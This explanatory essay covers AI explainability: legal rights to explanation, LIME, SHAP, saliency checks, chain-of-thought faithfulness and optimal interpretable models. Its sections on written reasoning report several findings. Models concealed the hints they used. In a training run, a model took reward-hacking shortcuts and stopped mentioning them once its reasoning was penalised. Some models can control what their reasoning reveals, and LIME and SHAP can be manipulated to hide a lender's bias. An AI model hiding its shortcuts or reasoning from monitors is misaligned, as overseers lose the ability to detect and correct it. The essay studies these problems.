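Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rule in the Austrian case, the article isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help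 an applicant whose loan officer followed a program's advice.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its starting date is now less clear. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the act's general starting date didn't change. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, so someone could argue that the right already exists. But it applies only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules were also postponed, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

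### The safety argument for inspection

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also begins with a bank, which a rejected mortgage applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its program is not given applicants' race. But its approval rate for Black applicants has been falling, and in a test with equally qualified applicants, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black applicants. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

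Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that AI programs that take over social functions from people should be transparent to inspection. They also want other properties, including predictability for the people affected and resistance to manipulation. Transparency can conflict with resistance to manipulation, because a dishonest applicant can study a decision tree that anyone can read.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a more ambitious argument about AI that can work in many fields. If such a system acts in situations its designers never imagined, they argue, people would have to verify what it is trying to do, since they couldn't verify its behaviour in every setting. A toaster's designer can imagine the situations in which it will be used and check that it is safe in each. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that its chess moves aimed at winning, but they couldn't check the moves themselves in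 advance, because a program whose moves they could predict would have played no better than they did.

If they are right, testing can't fully replace inspection, at least for very general systems. The pneumonia case is a small example of this problem, because the model was tested on data from asthma patients who received intensive care but was meant for use where some of them might not. But it isn't obvious that old-fashioned symbols would have provided the necessary check. Doctors could read MYCIN's goals, but Drew McDermott's warning about names applies to goals too, since a symbol called PROTECT-PATIENTS shows only what a programmer hoped the program would do.

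### Aspirin, loan officers and the case against worrying

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, thinks doctors have much less reason to insist on explanations than people suppose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has been used to stabilize moods for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and patients would have suffered if doctors had waited for an explanation.

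London also distrusts explanations because plausible ones have often led doctors astray. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that the patient may die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The reasoning was sensible, but a large trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths. London therefore thinks that whether a system has been carefully tested for the task it will perform matters more than whether anyone can explain how it works.

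This is a strong argument against demanding a mechanism, but it depends on what counts as a careful test. The heart trial assigned patients to the drug or a placebo and compared what happened to them. The pneumonia models had been tested only on old records, where the asthma pattern improved their results. A trial comparable to those for drugs would have let the models influence real decisions about who went home. The pneumonia team was planning such a trial and chose readable models because they were afraid of harming patients in it. Reading a model can't replace a trial, but it can keep some dangerous models from being tried on patients.

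*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and three colleagues, argues that it is an unfair double standard to demand a detailed account of a program's internal workings, since nobody asks a judge or loan officer what their neurons did. People accept reasons such as "you had missed too many payments", even though psychologists have found that people are often wrong about the causes of their own decisions. The paper argues that programs should have to give explanations at this same level.

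They are right about the level of explanation, and the CJEU's ruling largely agrees with them, since it treats a full description of the algorithm as a poor answer. The comparison with people is less reassuring about mistakes. A loan officer's strange prejudice about asthma would affect only that officer's applicants, and a colleague might notice it, whereas the same fault in a program would affect applicants at every branch. However, an investigator can run a program a thousand times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a loan officer.

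In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that researchers use words like "interpretable" and "explainable" without a clear shared meaning, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or knowing when to trust a result. They can often pursue those aims directly. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, the approval statistics revealed the discrimination before anyone opened the program. A bank could act on those statistics without learning about the addresses.

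Krishnan's approach works well for the last row of the table at the start of this section, where the applicant wants to contest a refusal. Knowing which facts would have changed the decision may be all she needs. The approach works less well for finding faults before use. The pneumonia researchers would have found the problem if they had tested the neural network on two patients who were identical except that one had asthma. They could even have changed each of the 46 inputs in turn. But there are 1,035 pairs of inputs and many more combinations of three or more, and an artificial patient may not resemble a real one. Statistics about discrimination are easier to collect because people already know which groups to compare, whereas nobody knew to compare patients with and without asthma until they read the rule.

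### Do people notice mistakes in a model they can see?

Writers in this debate usually assume that people who can read a model will use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same for everyone.

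The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so the display helped them understand it. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it.

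The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only a black box, although seeing it might have been expected to help them notice the mistake. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

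In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference.

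Ye and Johnson's study of auditors measured only persuasion. These experiments suggest that seeing how a model works won't necessarily help people spot its bad advice. The participants were members of the public doing a small paid task with one simple model, so the results may not apply to a doctor who uses the same program every day. Still, they are evidence against the common assumption that showing people how a model works can only help them.

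The experiments also include a case where inspection worked. To build the trap apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at the weights, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment with three. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Like the pneumonia researchers, they were reading the model to find its weaknesses, whereas the participants saw the weights while trying to price an apartment.

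## Can explanations added afterwards replace what was lost?

In the apartment experiments, the researchers could find their model's weak spot because it showed the price it assigned to each bathroom. Nobody can read off a comparable number for each input in a large neural network. Many researchers therefore leave the network unchanged and rely on post hoc explanations. If these were faithful, people could have both the network's predictions and something like MYCIN's trace.

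### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. It treats the model as a black box and only needs to be able to run it. One of their examples is a program that reads messages from old internet discussion groups and decides whether each came from a group on atheism or one on Christianity. To explain its verdict on a message, LIME goes through five steps:

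1. It makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the program on every copy and records the predicted probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher for copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model to the recorded probabilities. The inputs are simply whether each word is present, and the user limits how many words the model can include.
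5. It displays those words and their weights.

The fitting step minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the black box's prediction for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The program classified 94% of its test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than a coin toss.

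Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME was faithful by running it on readable models that used at most ten words per prediction, and it found more than 90% of those words. They also described cases where it must fail. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches can explain that, because the colour is everywhere. If the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case being explained, no straight line will fit it. LIME's results also depend on a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

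### SHAP: dividing up the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different approach called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP the "team" is the set of inputs, and the "winnings" are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of input i is

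φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary. The bracket on the right is the change in that average when input i is added to S. The factorials weight these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

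Suppose the lender replaces its regression with a black box that still uses only missed payments and debt. For one applicant, the averages are:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average predicted loss per 100 lent |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| Missed payments | 10 |
| Debt | 8 |
| Both | 20 |

With two inputs, both factorial weights are ½:

- Missed payments: ½(10 − 6) + ½(20 − 8) = 8
- Debt: ½(8 − 6) + ½(20 − 10) = 6

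The shares add up to 14, the gap between 6 and 20. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

But these shares don't show that the combination of problems mattered, which the lender's old trace would have shown through the AND in Rule 3. On their own, missed payments add 4 points and debt adds 2. Having both adds another 8, which SHAP splits evenly between them. An applicant who reads "8 for missed payments, 6 for debt" can't tell that 8 of the 14 points came from the combination.

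The exact calculation also becomes enormous. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample. Exact shares are easy to calculate only for certain models. In a linear model, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, an input's share is its weight times its distance from its average. If the lender applied this to its old regression, using the averages for people who had barely qualified, it would get 6 for missed payments and 1.5 for debt, the same figures as in the refusal letter.

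### Maps of a network that had forgotten everything

For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the map at each stage. This destroys what the network had learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

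Two of the methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized many layers, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

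Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps which failed were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any network. A person who sees a neatly outlined bird will naturally think the network was responding to the bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the *Sanity Checks* test depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed. The original test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to its own maps. The test can show that, for a particular task, a map doesn't depend on the network, but passing it doesn't prove that the map is correct.

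### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor for the refusal and another counted it as a factor against it.

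The researchers then compared six explanation methods. For a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but for individual pixels the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another method, SmoothGrad, was 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers chose a favourite method, used another arbitrary rule, or expressed uncertainty about what to do.

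Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the lender's regression, a straight-line fit to the raw inputs would recover the weights, 4 per missed payment and 10 for debt equal to a year's income. SHAP gives 6 for missed payments and 1.5 for debt. Debt ranks first by weight and second by SHAP, and both rankings are correct. But an applicant who receives only one ranking can't tell what it measures.

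A dishonest company can also manipulate the explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others from 2020 on how to make LIME and SHAP hide a model's bias. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real one. A lender could detect these cases and treat them fairly while still using the biased model on real applicants. MYCIN's builders could have put misleading names in their rules, but to keep a rule the program was using out of the printout, they would also have had to tamper with the printing routine.

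### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that if a SHAP explanation says debt added 6 to an applicant's predicted loss, it doesn't follow that paying some of it off would lower the prediction. An applicant who gets such an explanation will probably still read it as advice to pay off debt.

A model that uses only debt might predict 14 on average and 20 for an applicant whose debt is 0.75 of her income. SHAP would attribute the difference of 6 to debt, whatever the model predicts for debts just above or below hers. If the prediction rises to 22 at 0.7 before falling at lower debts, paying off a little would make her look worse. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, but she wants to know about someone almost identical to herself.

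The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Linear means that when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. If the possible models include simple bent lines, as neural networks do, then any share can come from a model whose prediction rises as the input increases or from one whose prediction falls. No rule for telling rising from falling by the shares can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. The rule's sensitivity and specificity, as defined for medical tests, can't add up to more than 1 in the worst case, and a coin toss also achieves 1.

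A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary small networks on five tabular data sets and three image sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they use the model's behaviour near the input being explained. On images, no method did much better than chance.

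Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to determine, with over 90% reliability, whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the size of the group. But one more run is enough to give an applicant a faithful answer about a single missed payment.

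Another proposal is to give credit to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting each input separately can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that crediting groups can avoid the problem. For the black-box lender, that could mean reporting one share for missed payments and debt together. The older methods are still in use, and in June 2026 *Statistical and Structural Approaches* described Shapley values as one of the most popular approaches to explainability.

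### The case for partial explanations

Engineers who use these methods to look for faults can reasonably reply that an explanation is useful if it suggests something to check, even if it isn't a complete trace.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately badly trained classifier that had to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which highlighted the snow.

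| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students got a second look at the pictures along with the explanations, and no group got only the second look, so the result may not be due entirely to LIME. In another experiment, people without training in machine learning used LIME's word lists to choose words to delete from the religion classifier. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new web pages.

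The same approach would probably have helped the pneumonia researchers. An explanation of the neural network's prediction for a patient with asthma might well have listed asthma as a reason for low risk, which a doctor would have questioned.

An engineer who follows a false lead from an explanation loses an afternoon. The risk is greater for a hospital that wants to be sure a network has no such fault, because the network may still use asthma even if the explanation doesn't mention it. Reconstructive explanation caused a similar problem for MYCIN's successors, but an engineer who doubted an explanation could still read the rules.

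### Models that write out their reasoning

Large language models can write explanations of their answers in English, which appears to make LIME and SHAP unnecessary. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor could ask one about an infection and read that the organism is a gram-negative rod, so it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. That explanation looks much like MYCIN's Rule 037.

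MYCIN's explanations were English versions of the code it had just run. A language model produces its text one piece at a time, using the network's weights to compute each piece. Everything it has written becomes input for what it writes next, so a line of reasoning can change the answer. But other influences can change the answer too, and nothing ensures that the text mentions them.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Researchers can also look for contradictory answers. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the rivers are swapped, and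 give a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did better than others on such tests, but were still not entirely faithful.

The best-known tests use hints. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint, quoted in *Reasoning for No Reason*, was that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. Some hints were right and others were wrong. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

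Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For hints that involved potentially harmful behaviour, the rates fell to 20% and 29%, according to the news site The Decoder. They also fell on harder questions. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

These figures depend a lot on the test. *Lie to Me* found that R1 acknowledged hints about 75% of the time, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found for the same model. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Even 75% would be a poor record for a trace, since MYCIN's traces included every rule it had used.

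### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A training accident at Google shows how written reasoning can become less faithful. AI companies often train models by rewarding successful solutions, and models sometimes learn to earn the reward with a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Developers penalize these shortcuts when they find them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

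During training, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the text would have thought the penalty was working.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. On that assumption, the number a careful reader could have caught from the text fell slightly, from 89 to 80, while the number nobody could have caught that way roughly quadrupled.

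This was one small run, and no product used the resulting model. But in a similar run at Google where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the first model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

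MYCIN's explanations and diagnoses came from the same rules, so they changed together. A language model's explanations and behaviour can change separately, so training that targets the explanations may improve only the explanations.

### Why people still read it

The accident is also evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful. At the start of the run, almost nine in ten of the model's shortcuts appeared openly in its reasoning, and nearly two thirds still did at the end. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal many shortcuts, but it can't prove that the model took no others.

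Models trained to reason at length also seem to be more open than older ones about what influences their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned misleading cues significantly more often than models without this training. The paper proposes that this is because their training rewards correct answers, which may favour reasoning that really leads to the answer.

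The hint tests may also make written reasoning look less informative than it is on difficult tasks. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do without written intermediate steps, the model has to write at least some of them, and a reader may be able to see what it is doing. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions didn't require written reasoning. The independent evaluator METR likewise argues in the title of a 2025 post that such reasoning "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites this post and a paper that calls the chance to monitor written reasoning "new and fragile".

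"Fragile" is a fair description, because some models can control what appears in their reasoning, which would help them hide something. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Models may also do some of their reasoning outside text. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's new Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. Any reasoning done this way leaves no text to check, so researchers have to look inside the network instead.

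## How can an interpretable model be learned from data?

People who need faithful explanations can also avoid large networks. Learning procedures can fit small decision trees, short lists of rules or sets of curves directly to past cases. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, and the explanations are faithful, as MYCIN's were, because the program prints the model it runs. It is hard to find a model that is small enough to read and still predicts well.

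### Growing a tree one question at a time

The best-known procedure for learning decision trees is CART (short for "classification and regression trees"), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It builds a tree from the top down, one question at a time. To compare possible questions it uses Gini impurity, for which Bau gives the formula

1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of a group's cases that belong to class k. The impurity is 0 if all the cases have the same outcome and 0.5 if they divide evenly between two outcomes.

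Suppose the lender has records of 100 old loans, of which 40 went bad. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. CART tries every threshold on every input and calculates the average impurity of the two groups that result, weighted by their size. Two of the candidates might be:

| Question | If yes | If no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the applicant miss two or more payments? | 30 loans, 20 bad | 70 loans, 20 bad | 0.42 |
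| Do debts exceed 0.47 of yearly income? | 40 loans, 30 bad | 60 loans, 10 bad | 0.32 |

The debt question has the lower impurity, so CART uses it for the first split. It then repeats the process within each group and finally prunes branches that add little.

CART is a greedy procedure, meaning that it takes the best next step and never revises it, so it can miss a simple, accurate tree. Suppose loans go bad when either the borrower's income or the repayment schedule is seasonal, but not both. A farmer who earns everything at harvest can't keep up with monthly instalments, and a clerk on a monthly salary can't find a large sum every autumn. If the four combinations of income and schedule are equally common, asking about either one alone leaves half the loans in each group bad, so neither question reduces the impurity. A tree with four leaves (endpoints) could ask both questions and classify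 every loan correctly, but CART may start with an irrelevant question that happens to reduce the impurity slightly and end up with a much bigger tree.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that a greedy procedure also doesn't show how far its tree falls short of the best one. Their program, GOSDT, searches for the best tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with 9 for a standard test data set called Monk 2.

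### A price for every leaf

To say which tree is best, someone has to decide how much accuracy a simpler tree is worth. GOSDT minimizes

R = error + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is a penalty for each leaf. The choice of λ can reverse the ranking of two trees:

| Penalty per leaf | Three leaves, 13% error | Eight leaves, 12% error | Better tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.130 + 0.015 = 0.145 | 0.120 + 0.040 = 0.160 | Three leaves |
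| 0.001 | 0.130 + 0.003 = 0.133 | 0.120 + 0.008 = 0.128 | Eight leaves |

With λ at 0.005, an extra leaf is justified only if it removes at least half a percentage point of error, and here five extra leaves together remove only one point. The data can't determine how much a reader's time matters, so a person has to choose λ. GOSDT can also use other measures in place of the plain error rate. A lender could, for example, count a bad loan as five times worse than a wrongly refused one.

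CORELS, an earlier program, applies the same idea to rule lists. A rule list is a series of IF-THEN rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used CORELS on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. It produced this list:

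- IF the person is 18–20 and male, THEN predict yes.
- ELSE IF the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict yes.
- ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict yes.
- ELSE predict no.

They found that such lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. Anyone can read this list and object, for instance, that it predicts every 19-year-old man in the records will reoffend.

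### Ruling out many models at once

There are too many possible rule lists to test them all. With 100 candidate conditions, there are over nine billion ways to choose five and put them in order. CORELS avoids testing most lists by using branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list as soon as no extension of it could beat the best list found so far.

The method works because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The first matching rule always decides a case, so if the first two rules get a loan wrong, it stays wrong whatever comes after them. For a partial list of K rules, the quantity

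(error made by these K rules) + λK

is therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins this way.

Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best list so far has an R of 0.145. The program considers a list whose first two rules already misclassify 14% of the loans. Any list that starts with these rules has an R of at least 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15, so the program discards them all. With 100 candidate conditions, the discarded lists include 912,576 lists of five rules.

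Angelino and colleagues add several other bounds:

- Each rule must decide at least a share λ of the cases, because otherwise it costs more than it could possibly save.
- If two loans look identical in the data but turned out differently, every list gets at least one of them wrong, so the program can count that mistake in advance.
- If two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, the program only needs to continue the more accurate one.

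When no partial lists remain, the program has proved that its best list is optimal. On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the optimal list within seconds and completed the proof in about ten minutes.

Trees are harder because there are many more of them. Each question splits the cases into two groups, and GOSDT can search for the best subtree for each group separately. It identifies each of these smaller problems by the cases in the group, so it has to solve a problem only once, even if different orders of questions lead to it. For example, the same applicants end up together whether the lender asks about debt or missed payments first.

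Numerical inputs add to the work, because a threshold could go between any two neighbouring values. Some other programs save time by ignoring thresholds between neighbouring cases that had the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shortcut reduced the best achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best programs in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. Researchers have since made the search faster. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a collection of trees too large for anyone to read, then uses it to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. A wrong guess could make GOSDT miss the best tree. *Branches* (2024) explores partial trees in a different order.

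"Optimal" means only that no other model of the same kind has a lower R on the training cases. The model may still do worse on new cases. An optimal rule list trained on the pneumonia records could also still treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and that people can't use them to make policy.

### Points that a clerk can add up

A scoring system is a model that people can apply without a computer. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with a common type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke.

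One way to make such a system is to round the weights of a regression. The lender uses a regression to refuse anyone for whom 2 + 4m + 10d is above 15, where m is missed payments and d is debt divided by annual income. A clerk could instead give two points for each missed payment and one for each full fifth of a year's income owed, and refuse anyone with seven or more. The applicant with three missed payments and debts of 0.75 of annual income gets nine points and is still refused.

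But rounding changes some decisions. An applicant with two missed payments and debts equal to 55% of income would be refused based on the predicted loss of 15.5, but gets the loan under the points system, with only six points. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method that avoids rounding by searching directly for the best whole-number points, with a penalty for each input used.

### One curve per input

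Trees and rule lists jump from one answer to another at a threshold. A generalized additive model (GAM), the kind of model that Caruana's group used on the pneumonia data, can change its prediction more gradually. With terms for pairs of inputs, its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. If the outcome is an amount, such as the loss on a loan, g can leave E[y] unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

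Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani devised GAMs in 1986 and used smooth curves. Bau describes the original fitting method, backfitting, which starts with rough curves and repeatedly adjusts each one to account for the errors that the others leave. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package, builds its curves out of small decision trees instead. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the procedure, which for the lender would go roughly like this:

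1. The program starts with flat curves, so it predicts the average loss for everyone.
2. For each old loan, it calculates the residual, which is the actual loss minus the predicted one.
3. It fits a small tree to the residuals using only missed payments, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve for missed payments.
4. It updates the residuals and does the same for debt, and then for every other input in turn.
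5. It goes through all the inputs again, many times over.

The fraction in step 3 is very small, so it hardly matters which input comes first. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) notes that the trees for each input add up to a single curve made of many small steps. The program then searches for the pairs of inputs that would improve its predictions most and fits terms for them in a similar way. According to *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), users can see each curve as an ordinary graph and each pair as a heatmap whose colours show the size of the effect.

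To explain one prediction, an EBM lists what each term added. If its predictions followed the same pattern as in the SHAP example, it could list a base of 6, plus 4 for missed payments, 2 for debt and a separate 8 for the combination. SHAP split that 8 evenly between missed payments and debt.

This works only if the display includes every term. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), EBMs can also have terms for three or more inputs, but these are typically unnecessary, and the overview of the model doesn't show them. If someone turned them on, the graphs would no longer describe the whole model.

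Users can edit an EBM by changing its curves, as the pneumonia researchers could have done for asthma. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate EBM possible and then having an expert edit it by removing or adding terms, because an accurate model can still contain effects that make no sense to someone who knows the subject. These edits may make the model less accurate.

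### Learning rules about relations

All these methods learn from tables with one row per case. Inductive logic programming (ILP) can also learn from facts about how things are related. An ILP program starts with background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for logical rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*).

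A family example, adapted from *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), shows how this works:

- **Background:** Ian is male. Ian is a parent of Tom. Tom is a parent of Kate.
- **Positive example:** Ian is Kate's grandfather.
- **Negative example:** Ian is not Tom's grandfather.

The program might first try the rule that A is B's grandfather if A is male. This is too general, because it also makes Ian the grandfather of Tom. Adding the condition that A is a parent of some person C doesn't help, since Ian is a parent. Adding that C is a parent of B gives

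grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

where the arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". For Kate, C is Tom. For Tom, nobody in the data can be C, so the rule correctly excludes him. The rule applies to any family, however large.

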